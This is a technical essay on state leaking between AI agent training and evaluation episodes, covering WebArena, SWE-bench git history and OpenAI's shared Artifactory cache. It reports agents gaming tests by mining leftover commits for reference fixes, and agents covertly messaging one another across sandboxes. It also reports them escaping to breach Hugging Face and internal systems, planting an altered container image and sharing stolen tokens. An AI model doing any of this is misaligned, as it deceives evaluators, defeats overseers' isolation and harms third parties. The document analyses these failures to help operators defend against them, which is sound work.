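The paper gives no rate of leakage, but its run times help explain why people skip resets. One pass through VisualWebArena's 910 tasks took 2 days and 20 hours without resets and 3 days and 18.5 hours with them, about a third longer. After the researchers rewrote the environment code to run copies in parallel, the whole set took just over 12 hours with resets on by default. Most of the original run time came from the old design, so an operator with enough machines has little reason to accept the leakage.

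When tasks run in parallel without separate copies of the sites, two agents logged in to the same shop account can add items to one cart, and the first to check out may buy the other's items too. Resetting the shop between tasks wouldn't prevent the mix-up, and resetting it while one agent was still working would erase that agent's progress.

*One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) lets a model keep learning from the tasks on which it is tested. The researchers run a sequence of 108 WebArena tasks in three rounds and restore the sites at the start of each round because "a later round would otherwise inherit what an earlier one left behind". This prevents an earlier attempt at a task from affecting a later attempt at the same task, but changes to the sites persist within a round. The shop has 40 of the tasks, the most of the four sites, so the last task there can follow 39 others that used the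 same database.

The researchers also give every method the tasks in the same order, which removes differences due to order alone. The sites still differ between methods, because a method that completes more tasks changes more in the databases. The phone tasks in the same study don't have this problem, since the benchmark restores the device before each one.

A disputed WebArena score may also have causes other than state left over from earlier tasks. *WebATLAS* (2025) notes that people could complete only 78% of the original tasks, which is one reason many researchers use WebArena-Lite, a checked subset of 165. Measuring an order effect would require running the same tasks in different orders or on fresh sites and comparing the results, and none of these papers reports such a test.

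### Grading what the agent sent

ServiceNow's revised benchmark, WebArena-Verified, reduces one of these risks by changing the evidence the grader uses. According to *Environment Maps* (2026), it inspects a record of the traffic between browser and site and treats tasks differently depending on whether they retrieve information, change something or navigate to a page. If an earlier agent's post is still on the forum, the current agent's record would not contain a request to publish it, so an agent that did nothing should fail.

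Traffic records don't help with the question about the latest order, because the agent would still see the lamp and give an answer that differs from the reference. They also don't help when GitLab prevents an agent from creating a project. So WebArena-Verified still needs resets, and ServiceNow's *environment control* describes a small service inside each site's container that accepts reset requests over the network. This makes it easier for a training program to reset a site between tasks without controlling Docker itself, but someone has to program it to do so.

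WebChoreArena, a successor with longer and more tedious tasks, still uses WebArena's websites and so requires the same care with resets.

### Separate records on a shared server

*OSWorld 2.0* gives each agent its own state on a shared server. Most of its websites store everything a task can change, such as the messages in an inbox, in a structured text record. A cookie named `user_id` determines which record the site uses, so two agents with different cookies can use the same email site at once and see different inboxes. The setup program writes the starting record before a task, and a reset can remove that record and any files uploaded under the same identity.

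This is similar to CUA-Sandbox's design and much faster than replacing a server. It also matters for tasks that change while the agent works, such as those where an email arrives partway through with a new requirement. If a reset left that email in the inbox, the next agent would know the requirement from the start, making its task easier.

The separation works only if each agent has a different identity and keeps it. If two parallel runs received the same `user_id`, they would share an inbox, as two WebArena agents share a cart. An agent might also change the cookie or call the address the setup program uses to edit records, unless the operator blocks both.

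*OSWorld 2.0* reports that, in 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents extracted hidden application state in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. The paper does not describe an agent reaching another agent's record, and its quality checks covered ways to gain credit through browser storage and the sites' programming interfaces. But the percentages suggest that a cookie is a weak barrier between agents' records unless the server also checks who is using it.

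A few sites, including GitLab and the teaching platform Moodle, are complete applications with their own accounts and databases. A cookie that selects a text record would not keep agents separate on these sites, so the operator presumably needs another way to reset the sites.

Small faults could affect comparisons between models because the benchmark has so few tasks that each is worth 0.93 percentage points. In their best results, Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.7 completed 20.6% and 18.2% of tasks, a difference of fewer than three tasks. Nothing in the paper suggests that residue caused the difference, but a fault in three tasks would be enough to hide or create one of that size.

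### Which environments train agents

Developers both train and evaluate models on the original OSWorld and WebArena families, so state left over from earlier tasks can affect what a model learns as well as its published score.

| Environment | What persists without a full reset | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld and OSWorld-Verified | The desktop, if the system skips the reversion | Evaluation; *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* also draws on some tasks to generate training data |
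| OSWorld 2.0 | The desktop, website records and uploaded files | Evaluation |
| WebArena | All changes to the sites' databases | Training and evaluation |
| VisualWebArena | The same; some tasks require a reset of a particular site | Evaluation, and learning during testing |
| WebArena-Lite | The same as WebArena | Evaluation |

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* labels WebArena "same env" relative to its training data. A model trained in that environment may have seen sites that other agents had already changed. If the evaluation starts from clean sites, a habit that worked on the changed sites could lower the model's score.

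*OS-Omni* (2026) is designed for interactive learning and evaluation on five operating systems. It reverts a snapshot on Linux, restores a clean copy of the machine's storage on Windows, and clones a prepared machine or simulator on macOS and iOS. On Android, it uses commands to reset the applications and device settings. This is closer to cleaning the device than replacing it, so it can miss a setting that nobody thought to include. An operator who trains one agent on all five systems could have clean starts on four and leftover changes on Android, and an average score across the systems would not reveal the problem.

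## SWE-bench: repositories reset to an old commit with their history intact

SWE-bench had leftovers before any agent used it, unlike WebArena, where they come from earlier agents. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 popular Python projects, and each should start from the repository as it stood just before the fix. In some tasks the working files were correct, but the repository's stored history still contained the solution.

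### A reset with three commits

Git records a project as a series of *commits*, each saving a version of the files and linking to the previous commit. Suppose commit 1 has a bug in `dates.py`, commit 2 fixes it, and commit 3 updates the manual. The maintainers then give commit 3 a *tag*, a lasting name such as `v2.0`. An agent asked to fix the bug should start from commit 1.

Epoch AI, a research organization that runs SWE-bench and other benchmarks, has published the script that prepares one of the Django tasks. First, `git clone` downloads the whole project, which in this example includes commits 2 and 3. Then `git reset --hard` moves back to commit 1 and restores its files, and `git remote remove origin` deletes the connection to the online copy. The agent's copy of `dates.py` now contains the bug. If the agent runs `git log`, it sees only commit 1, because commits link only to earlier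 commits.

Commits 2 and 3 are still in the hidden `.git` directory, and an agent may have several ways to reach them.

| What leads to commit 3 | How an agent could use it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Git's record of the online main branch | `git log --all` | `git remote remove origin` |
| The tag `v2.0` | `git log --all` or `git checkout v2.0` | Deleting the tag |
| The *reflog*, Git's list of earlier positions, and a pointer to the position before the reset | `git reflog` | Expiring the list and deleting the pointer |
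| No name at all, but the commit is still stored | `git fsck --lost-found` | Pruning unreachable commits |

The script removes only the first of these. An agent that reaches commit 3 can follow its link back to commit 2, and `git show` will print the lines that fixed the bug. Git keeps unnamed commits for a while so that people can recover work after a mistaken reset. Cleaning the working files more thoroughly wouldn't help, because the commits aren't stored in those files.

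An Epoch AI engineer warned early on that a model could check out a future tag or recover unnamed commits, but thought this unlikely with the models of the time. Epoch AI left the history in its own copies of the images, which were meant to match the originals. In the Django image that the engineer examined, the history took up 291 of the top layer's 330 megabytes.

### The problem made public in September 2025

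In September 2025, an issue on the SWE-bench project's GitHub page reported that agents were reading later commits in SWE-bench Verified. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 was working on a bug in pytest 5.2.4. It searched the full commit history, noted that later versions had fixed the bug, and set out to apply the same fix.

Agents were confirmed to have used the intact history, but nobody knew how often. The people who reported the problem had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check existing runs. A member of the SWE-bench team replied that the problem had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs, but gave no figures. That estimate may be right, since others on the team had read many runs without noticing the behavior. However, reading a sample can easily miss something rare.

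The team explained that its earlier code was supposed to remove commits made after the reset point but had failed to do so. It released new container images without those commits. Operators who had already downloaded the old images would have to replace them to get the fix.

Team members also said that only recent models seemed to exploit the leftover commits. One suggested that these models might have learned to do so during reinforcement learning, which is plausible but untested. The images had always contained the commits, so a lack of suspicious runs with older models was poor evidence that the reset worked.

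SWE-bench publishes logs of the runs submitted to its leaderboard. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that these logs let people assess the problem's effect on published results. CAISI also found that AI reviewers were better at spotting unintended solutions when they had the reference patch for comparison. To detect the use of a leftover commit, a reviewer would look for a command that displayed the fix, followed by a patch that closely matched it. A matching patch alone is weaker evidence, because a one-line bug may have only one sensible fix and the public repository may have been in the model's original training data.

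### How much a leftover fix changes a score

Later benchmarks had the same fault. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the coding-model developer Poolside, describes leftover history in SWE-bench Pro and Multi-SWE-bench, and leftover tags in SWE-bench Multilingual. Correcting the SWE-bench images did not fix these benchmarks because they use their own images.

The data company Datacurve found that SWE-bench Pro's containers included the full commit history, with the reference solution in it, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026). Most models ignored the history, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 used it in more than 12% of the rollouts that Datacurve reviewed. Cursor, which makes a code editor, found that a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, mined the history in 9% of its rollouts.

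Neither percentage is the amount by which the leftovers raised a score. Suppose a model copies the fix in 12% of its rollouts and always passes when it does. If it would have failed all of those tasks on its own, its score rises by 12 percentage points. If it would have solved 60% of them anyway, the increase is only

0.12 × (1 − 0.60) = 4.8 percentage points.

Only models that look at the history can benefit from it, so the fault can also change how models rank, even when they all start from identical images.

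Running the same model with and without the leftover history would measure its effect directly. Cursor came close to this by rerunning SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual with the history hidden, and it reports a growing gap between these scores and the ordinary ones. But the reruns also blocked most network access, so the gap partly reflects the loss of solutions that agents would have found online and of any honest work that needed the network.

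### History left by earlier attempts

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide to testing agents, reports that in some internal evaluations Claude gained an "unfair advantage" on certain tasks by reading Git history left over from previous trials (the guide's term for attempts at a task). In SWE-bench, the leftover commits came from the project's own developers instead.

Anthropic observed the behavior and judged that it had helped, but its guide doesn't give the number of trials or estimate the advantage. It also doesn't explain how the history passed from one trial to the next, or whether the earlier trials were attempts at the same task. The guide is about evaluation, so it isn't evidence that the same thing happened in Anthropic's training.

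For example, an agent might fix `dates.py` and commit its work. If the operator then runs `git reset --hard` to return to commit 1 and reuses the repository for the next attempt, the bug is back, but the first agent's commit is still in the reflog, where the second agent can find it.

Starting every attempt in a new container from the original image would prevent an agent from reading commits left by an earlier one, as long as the repository isn't on a shared disk. It would not have helped with SWE-bench, where the image itself contained the developers' fix. Removing future commits from the image doesn't prevent an agent from adding new ones that a later agent can read.

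Carry-over of this kind can inflate an agent's average success rate without changing its chance of succeeding at least once. Suppose an agent solves a task 20% of the time on its own and makes eight attempts in a row in the same repository. In the worst case, every attempt after the first success copies that solution. Attempt *i* then passes with probability 1 − 0.8ⁱ, and the average over the eight attempts is about 58% instead of 20%. The chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, with or without the carry-over, because copying can begin only after a genuine success. An operator who tracked only this second measure, which Anthropic calls pass@k, would not detect the carry-over.

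### Hiding the history during an episode

*LEGO-RL*, an August 2026 paper on training coding agents, treats readable history as a threat to the reward. Before the agent starts, the system reduces the repository's history to a single commit with the same files. The agent can still make new commits and compare versions of its own work, but it can't look up the project's earlier or later history. After the agent finishes, the system restores the original history before the tests run.

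Some tests need that history. Many Python projects, for example, set their version number from the latest tag, so a repository without tags can build with the wrong version and fail a test unrelated to the bug. Restoring the history only for grading avoids such false failures.

The timing matters because *LEGO-RL* grades in the agent's own sandbox. A program the agent left running in the background could wait for the history to reappear, copy the fix and change the files before the tests began. The paper reports no such case. An operator could prevent this by stopping the agent's processes before restoring the history, or by restoring it only in a separate grading container.

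Before they added these protections, the developers found agents reading Git history at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%. Those figures probably overstate how often agents copied a fix, since an agent can also read history for ordinary research, such as finding out why someone wrote a certain line. The paper doesn't define what counts as reading history or specify whether the percentages refer to rollouts or tasks.

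If these rates are shares of rollouts, even the lower one would matter in training. With eight independent rollouts per group, at least one would read the history in about 31% of groups at a rate of 4.6%, and in about 84% at a rate of 20.5%. When the history contains the fix, the algorithm might then reinforce searching the history, as with other leftover answers that only some rollouts find.

Removing the local history can also lead agents to look for the fix online. Poolside shows an agent that tried to download Django's repository from GitHub and search it for the relevant commits, though the command failed. In *LEGO-RL*, agents downloaded the reference fix at a rate of 1.9% before the developers restricted the network with a firewall. The firewall runs in a separate, privileged container that the agent cannot change, and its rules differ between stages of the task. It must be active whenever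 the history is hidden, because most of these projects are public.

### How much history an agent should have

The main objection to hiding the history is that real developers have it. They use it to find when a bug first appeared, why someone wrote a strange-looking line, and whether an earlier fix failed. An agent trained on single-commit repositories gets no practice at this. In an evaluation without the history, a model that is good at using it loses an advantage it would have in real work.

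But this argument only supports keeping commits from before the reset point, and the answer to the task is in later ones. As Epoch AI argues, the model should have the history a human developer would have had, without anything added after the fix. A developer working on a new bug can't look up a fix that hasn't been written, so a model that learns to search for one in training picks up a habit that will usually fail in real use. Developers do sometimes check whether a newer version already fixes a problem, and an operator could reasonably train that skill. It would need separate tasks, because a benchmark for repairing bugs should not give the same credit for finding someone else's fix.

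The software company Superconductor removes the commits made after the starting point and keeps the current branch with its earlier history. Its cleanup deletes all remotes, tags and other branches, clears the reflog and temporary pointers, and then prunes every commit that no remaining name leads to. In the three-commit example, this would delete commits 2 and 3 and keep commit 1 and any earlier history. The company added this step after finding that agents had looked for reference solutions, and it also restricts their web access.

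Keeping the earlier history is more realistic than reducing the repository to a single commit, but it is easier to get wrong. One forgotten tag can preserve the fix and every commit before it, and the SWE-bench team's first attempt to hide later commits failed. With a single commit, the operator only has to check that the repository contains no others. Cursor accepts the loss of realism for tests built from old public repositories but prefers tests built from private ones, where agents can use their tools more freely. CAISI also lists deleting Git history as a possible remedy but warns that the right choice depends on the benchmark.

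There is little evidence on how much removing past history harms training. With one of the agent programs tested in *LEGO-RL*, training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 64.0% to 70.4%, so a model can improve without seeing a project's past. *LEGO-RL* did not train a second model with the past kept and only the future removed, which would show whether access to the past leads to a larger improvement.

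## OpenAI's package cache: notes that outlasted training episodes

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents left notes for one another on a package server outside their sandboxes. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, but many used the same server, so one agent's notes were still available to the next and could outlast an episode or even a whole training run. Replacing the repository or the image, which removes leftover Git history, would not have removed these notes.

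Most of the public evidence comes from an OpenAI technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, both published on August 26, 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the period from June 26 to July 13 using records that OpenAI supplied. It did not investigate how the behavior arose in training.

### Why isolated sandboxes shared a server

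OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own containers, many without internet access. But agents that write software often need to install packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. According to OpenAI, this reduced agents' direct contact with the outside world and was more reliable than using public package sites.

A server of this kind works as a cache. When a container requests a package, the server checks its own store. If the package isn't there, the server downloads it from a public site, keeps a copy and passes it on. The next container to request that package gets the stored copy. The server therefore needs internet access even though the containers have none.

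Many of OpenAI's jobs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, which allowed them to write files, so agents could leave and read notes without exploiting any flaw in the software. METR explains that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could also see traces of each other before any of them tried to communicate. One agent noticed that the cache listed paths that others had fetched.

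When a cache fetches items on demand, a read request can leave data behind, so removing permission to upload files does not make the cache read-only. METR found that some agents communicated by requesting web pages with made-up names, which the server then stored.

The notes were on another machine, so no method of giving an agent a fresh container would have removed them. During the July evaluations, containers sometimes reset partway through a run, which returned the agent to an earlier state and erased its memory of recent work. Its messages stayed on the server, and some agents apparently began saving notes there so that they would survive resets.

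### From a stray file to a message board

The earliest file that OpenAI attributes to an agent dates from April 20, 2026. On May 8, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried and failed to get internet access through Artifactory, but wrote a file to the server while trying.

Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Its recorded reasoning shows it doubted this would work. On May 13, other agents exploring the server began to find such notes, and over time they added their own requests and replies.

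Whether these agents were in training matters because an evaluation normally doesn't change the model. SC Media (2026), reporting on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, says the agents in May were being evaluated. OpenAI's report places both episodes in training runs. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, checked the recording of the talk and found that the speakers had described reinforcement learning with a reward signal. A note that helped an agent in May could therefore have affected what the model learned.

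According to Willison, on June 11 OpenAI began training another experimental model meant to be highly persistent. This model had access to Artifactory and could use messages left by earlier models. OpenAI confirms that the research model behind most of the July activity trained while the message board was available, but it does not report in how many training episodes the model read a message or how many rewards changed as a result.

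By June 17, agents were also exchanging messages on a second Artifactory server. On June 26, an agent in a cybersecurity evaluation found that agents with different tasks had made a bulletin board out of *properties*, the labels Artifactory attaches to stored files.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory to communicate, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how important the messages were.

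### The July rebuild and the second board

The agents' activity overloaded the server, which went down late on July 4. The next day OpenAI took the server offline and preserved its storage, and on July 6 the company switched to a new installation. It also removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked some of the routes that agents had misused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the clearing of the message board as a side effect of this work. At the time, the company believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

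Evaluations resumed on July 7, and the first agents in METR's records started at about 21:00 UTC that day. Within 20 hours, some were communicating again by requesting pages with made-up names. The main board began at about 23:00 on July 8, when an agent stuck on an impossible task created a directory on the server with a request for help in its name. The agent had learned about seven hours earlier that it could create directories. OpenAI dates the first message of this kind to 16:01, probably the time of the same agent's first test.

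The old messages probably did not survive the rebuild. OpenAI told METR that the new installation was empty. METR did not verify this, but the transcripts are consistent with it. The agent that started the main board needed hours to work out that directory names could carry messages, and it did not know about the other board that had started earlier the same day. Using directory names was also new, since agents had previously used files and properties. More than 50 agents found the new board within a few hours, so some agent would probably have found the old messages quickly if they had still been there.

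OpenAI's report does not say whether anyone cleared the second Artifactory server. METR suggests that the agents' habit of starting messages with "zz" came from a repository called `zzhacked`, which the first agent saw in the cache. METR does not explain where that repository came from. Other agents had been using the second server for most of a day, so it was not necessarily left over from the first server.

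The practice may have survived in the model, which had trained while the first board existed. Rebuilding a server doesn't change a model's parameters. The agents appear to have rediscovered the method, but the earlier training may have made them more inclined to look for one.

After the rebuild, data again passed from one group of agents to another. On July 19, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access to Artifactory using key material and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache that anyone could read. METR also found that agents arriving after July 13 copied a method of signing messages from earlier users of the board. In July, agents that used the board went on to break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

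### What was on the board

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 6% of them took part. In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages.

A directory name can hold only short text, so agents cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces and gave each piece its own entry. METR identified 5,855 files, spread across 1.05 million entries, and decoded 4,489 of them. The part of the cache that held the board contained about 20 million entries. After a first inspection of the entries that were not messages, METR judged that fewer than 5% of them looked like ordinary use of a package server.

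Agents shared advice, reports of what had failed, and working code for reaching the internet and moving files. On July 10, an agent also posted login tokens for 14 Hugging Face accounts, which it had found in a public dataset. Agents in other evaluations could then use the tokens.

Some of this material passed directly between attempts at the same task. The agent that had started the main board sent a compressed file of notes to a newer agent, which had the same assignment and a much larger remaining budget. The newer agent decided not to inspect some source code because the first agent had already done so. OpenAI had meant the two attempts to be independent, but the second began with the results of many hours of the first one's work.

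The notes changed what agents did, but not necessarily their scores. OpenAI reports that the agents' elaborate attempts to satisfy the evaluation's grader did not improve their scores, because the agents were wrong about what it checked. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have missed a large isolation failure.

A shared cache can also alter the clean state that new environments start from. Starting on July 9, an agent tried to make Artifactory store an altered container image under a trusted image's name, and it succeeded. Any environment that later fetched the trusted image through the cache could have started from the altered copy, so creating a new container would have brought in the agent's changes. OpenAI found no evidence that any environment did so.

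METR's figures have limits. METR relied on AI agents to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long, and these agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. The records also leave out some messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, although OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorized communication through Artifactory in that period. There is no similar count for the training runs in May and June, which matter more for what the models learned.

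### Who gains from a note

An agent can be rewarded for reading notes within a single episode. If it passes a task because of a note, training reinforces the search that found the note, as it would with any other leftover answer.

Writing a note for a later episode is different, because the writer's reward depends only on its own result. Suppose writing the note takes time or attention that lowers the writer's average reward by *w*, and the note raises the next episode's reward by *h*. When training treats the episodes separately, the writer receives only the loss of *w*. The gain of *h* goes to the reader and reinforces the reader's actions.

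If the algorithm scores each attempt against others at the same task, leaving a note can hurt the attempt that writes it. For example, if all eight attempts in a group would have failed, but one passes because of a note left by another, the writer's advantage falls from 0 to −0.38.

Writing notes could still become more common in several ways, the simplest being that a note helps the agent that wrote it. An agent on a long task may save notes and reread them after losing track of its work. It may also post a question and get an answer before its episode ends, which is more likely when thousands of agents work at once for several days. In both cases the reward reinforces writing notes, and a by-product is that the notes remain available in later episodes.

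Reward can also reinforce writing to the board when it did not help the agent pass. Group relative policy optimization gives every action in an attempt the same advantage when the only reward comes at the end. If agents that visit the board usually both read and write, a pass that came from reading will also reinforce writing. OpenAI has not published enough about its algorithm to show whether this happened.

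A third way is for the developer to choose between models on the basis of many episodes. Suppose each candidate model has its own cache and runs *N* episodes in sequence, each leaving a note for the next. Every episode pays *w* and all but the first gain *h*, so the average reward changes by

*h* × (*N* − 1)/*N* − *w*.

With *N* = 100, *h* = 0.05 and *w* = 0.001, the average rises by about 0.049. A developer who kept the higher-scoring model would be selecting for helpful notes, even though no single episode was rewarded for writing one. But this selection works only if a model's notes help its own later episodes more than they help its rivals. If every candidate shared one server, a model that only read notes would get the same benefit without the loss from writing them. OpenAI's models did share servers, and the company does not describe choosing between models in this way, so such selection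 is probably not the main explanation.

Finally, an agent may carry over a habit from tasks where helping was rewarded. OpenAI trains some models to divide a task among several agents, which exchange information through an official tool. Helping another agent can then raise the reward for their shared task. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from this training.

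### The reasons agents gave

The first messages on both boards were requests for help, which fits the idea that agents wrote for their own benefit. According to OpenAI's review of its training runs, notes on shared systems often began as external memory or as a test of the system. Other agents then found the notes and inferred that other agents were present.

Self-interest explains much less of what followed, because in most cases the agents shared freely, with no clear benefit to their own tasks. METR counted 37,386 messages that shared information or ideas on the main board between July 7 and July 13, compared with 19,261 questions or requests. It found a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered help in return for help, but these were a very small part of the activity. It did not notice agents trying to profit from the others' work while contributing nothing.

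Agents often wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective". One described a contribution as altruistic because it would see no result after its own run ended. According to SC Media, Eric Wallace of OpenAI said at Black Hat that agents had reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time. Some agents ran experiments that could end their own attempts to give the others information.

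Many of these volunteers had little to lose because they had small budgets left or believed they could no longer pass. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then judged that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed to take part. In the terms above, *w* was close to zero, so training would have done little to discourage such behavior even if it had never rewarded it.

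A habit carried over from teamwork fits this evidence best of the explanations above, because it accounts for why agents helped when they gained nothing from it. But an agent's written reasoning does not show which training produced the habit. It could also have come from the human writing that models learn from, in which strangers often answer each other's questions.

OpenAI used AI monitors to search one of the research model's training runs for unauthorized communication. The overall rate stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training may have reinforced exchanges that helped agents pass. However, the increase could also have happened without any change in the model, because notes accumulate on a server that nobody clears, leaving more for later agents to find.

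OpenAI could separate the two explanations by running early and late versions of the model on the same tasks, each with an empty server, and comparing how often they start leaving notes. If the late version did so more often, the cause would be in the model. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports such a test.

### Poor isolation or a learned tendency

This can be read as an ordinary failure to separate users. OpenAI gave many jobs the same credential and a shared store that kept what they wrote, which is enough to explain why notes lasted from one episode to the next. The same arrangement would have leaked files between human programmers. DeepSeek's agents also obtained answers from package mirrors, so the weakness is not specific to OpenAI.

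The incomplete reset does not explain why agents looked for a shared store, or why they built a second board within a day of starting work on an empty server. Another possible explanation is that training had taught the model to gather information, access and tools beyond what its task allowed. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing of its systems increased during one of the research model's training runs, and that some of this probing had earned reward. METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents as they joined the attack on Hugging Face. An AI system labeled 66 of them as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, but METR did not check these labels closely.

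In the same sample, however, 97 agents wanted information about the grader or access to it, so most were still trying to pass their tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be mentioned as one that some model had solved. Agents therefore seem to have sought outside resources mainly when they were stuck. This is less alarming than gathering resources for their own sake, but it led to the same intrusions.

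The speed with which agents set up the second board is weaker evidence of a learned tendency than it seems, because a capable model with an impossible task, a large budget and only one reachable service might examine that service closely whatever its earlier training. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. Sol's involvement would count against a habit specific to the research model, but OpenAI found improvised communication in the training of several models and does not say whether Sol was one of them.

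Poor isolation and a learned tendency could both have contributed, and OpenAI has responded to both. The agent's reason for writing the notes matters little for resets, because restoring the store to its starting state after each episode removes them whether the agent wrote them out of habit, by accident or to help itself.

### Which remedies deal with persistence

OpenAI's measures affect leftover data and internet access differently.

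| Measure | Effect on leftover notes and files | Effect on internet access |
|---|---|---|
| New Artifactory installation, July 6 | Cleared them once | Blocked the known routes |
| Removing Artifactory from the research sandboxes, from July 20 | Removed the shared store | Removed the main route |
| Running sandboxes in microVMs, from July 20 | None on outside servers | Makes escape from a sandbox harder |
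| Monitoring agents' reasoning | Can reveal agents using them | Can reveal attempts to gain access |
| Training without internet access, from October 1 | None by itself | Removes it |
| Allowing only authorized communication between agents | Depends on whether it covers stored data | None |

The July 6 rebuild cleared the stored messages, but agents could still write to the new installation and read one another's entries, so messages began to accumulate again as soon as the agents returned. On July 20, OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. It then blocked the research sandboxes from accessing Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment. Removing the service is the most direct remedy for persistence, though agents still need another source of packages.

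OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25 and locked away its parameters. This addressed any habits the model had learned from the first board, which the rebuild could not remove because they were stored in the parameters.

OpenAI is also training models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents, and to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. This should make agents less likely to look for notes or act on them. But an agent can ignore every message on a server and still install an altered package from it, so this training doesn't remove the need for a clean package store.

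Monitoring can catch an agent that reasons openly about leaving a message. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. Monitors do not delete anything, so someone still has to find and remove whatever the agent left.

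In October, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without internet access. It said it had paused training in September and restarted under this policy on October 1. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents now use an "offline world" of stored web material instead of live sites, and only authorized agents may communicate.

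Cutting off the internet would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face but not the first notes. The agent that left the first one in May wanted a missing file, and it wrote to a server that OpenAI ran internally. According to OpenAI, its training run even had internet access, through a controlled web cache. The new store of web material could also hold residue if agents can change it or leave traces in it by making requests, but Engadget does not report whether they can. A fixed, read-only copy would avoid this problem. A store that fetches missing pages on request could collect made-up names as Artifactory did, and OpenAI's August plan still allowed some research jobs to fetch live pages through a cache, case by case.

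Engadget also reports that agents testing the new environment escaped from its virtual machines and found a way to communicate through a processor's cache by timing how long data took to load. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that allowed the escapes and added checks for attempts to collaborate. The timing channel is a smaller problem for resets because the cache holds data too briefly to carry notes from one day to the next.

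An operator who wants to keep a package server could apply copy-on-write to it. Each episode would start with the same fixed set of packages and a private layer for any additions, which the operator would delete when the episode ended. The operator would also have to give agents separate credentials and hide their requests from one another. If a package was missing, a process outside the agents' control would have to add it to the fixed set between episodes. Some tasks would fail for lack of a package, but agents could no longer add to the shared store just by making a request.

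## Build runners and serverless workers: credentials that outlive a job

OpenAI's agents could write to the company's package server because many jobs shared one credential. Most leftover files matter only inside the environment that holds them, but a password, key or access token works from any machine that can reach the service that accepts it. The next agent may be able to use a leftover credential to act outside its sandbox, with permissions that it wasn't given for its task.

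Developers who describe their agent training rarely report how often credentials survive from one episode to the next. Two older kinds of infrastructure also reuse workers: build systems, which compile and test software when developers change it, and serverless platforms, which run short pieces of code on request. Their operators document in some detail what persists, but not how often credentials have carried over.

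### A token left on a build runner

GitHub Actions, the build service of the code-hosting company GitHub, runs jobs on machines called *runners*. According to Microsoft's *Manage runners*, every job on GitHub's own runners gets a clean machine, while an organization that supplies its own *self-hosted* runners may use one machine for many jobs.

Suppose a job logs in to a package registry to publish a package, and the login tool saves an access token to `.npmrc` in the home directory. A second job then starts on the same machine under the same user account. Even if this job only has to label bug reports, any command it runs can read the file and publish packages with the token.

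GitHub's *Self-Hosted Runners*, a guide to running AI agents in these workflows, lists what GitHub cleans up after a job: a temporary directory, the containers on the agent's network, and the workspace that holds the code. The list doesn't include the home directory, so the token would probably remain there.

Organizations put some credentials on the machine deliberately. GitHub (2022) wrote that many stored secrets on self-hosted runners for tasks such as releasing software, and that any workflow in the repository could reach those secrets. Administrators can now reserve a group of runners for chosen workflows. This limits which jobs can run after an earlier one but doesn't clean the machine between them.

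The alternative is an *ephemeral* runner, which accepts only one job. GitHub removes it from the list of available runners when the job ends, but the operator has to automate wiping the machine, according to GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines*. If the operator registers the same machine again without wiping it, the next job gets the previous job's home directory.

Ephemeral runners have drawbacks besides start-up time. Their logs vanish with the machine, so GitHub recommends sending them to outside storage first. The program that adds and removes runners also needs a powerful credential, which for an organization means an access token with administrator rights. RunsOn's *Security*, a runner vendor's account of its own product, describes keeping that credential in a separate control system that jobs cannot read. RunsOn also keeps a warm pool of machines started in advance,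 but gives each only one job.

### A clean machine with an old cache

A cache can carry job one's token to a new machine. GitHub's *cache action usage* describes the steps. A job names a directory to cache and a key, which usually includes a fingerprint of the project's dependency list. If no cache has that key, GitHub saves the directory when the job succeeds. A later job with the same key gets those files, whichever machine it runs on. If the directory contained a token, the later job gets that too.

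| Runner for job two | Token in the home directory | Token in a cached directory |
|---|---|---|
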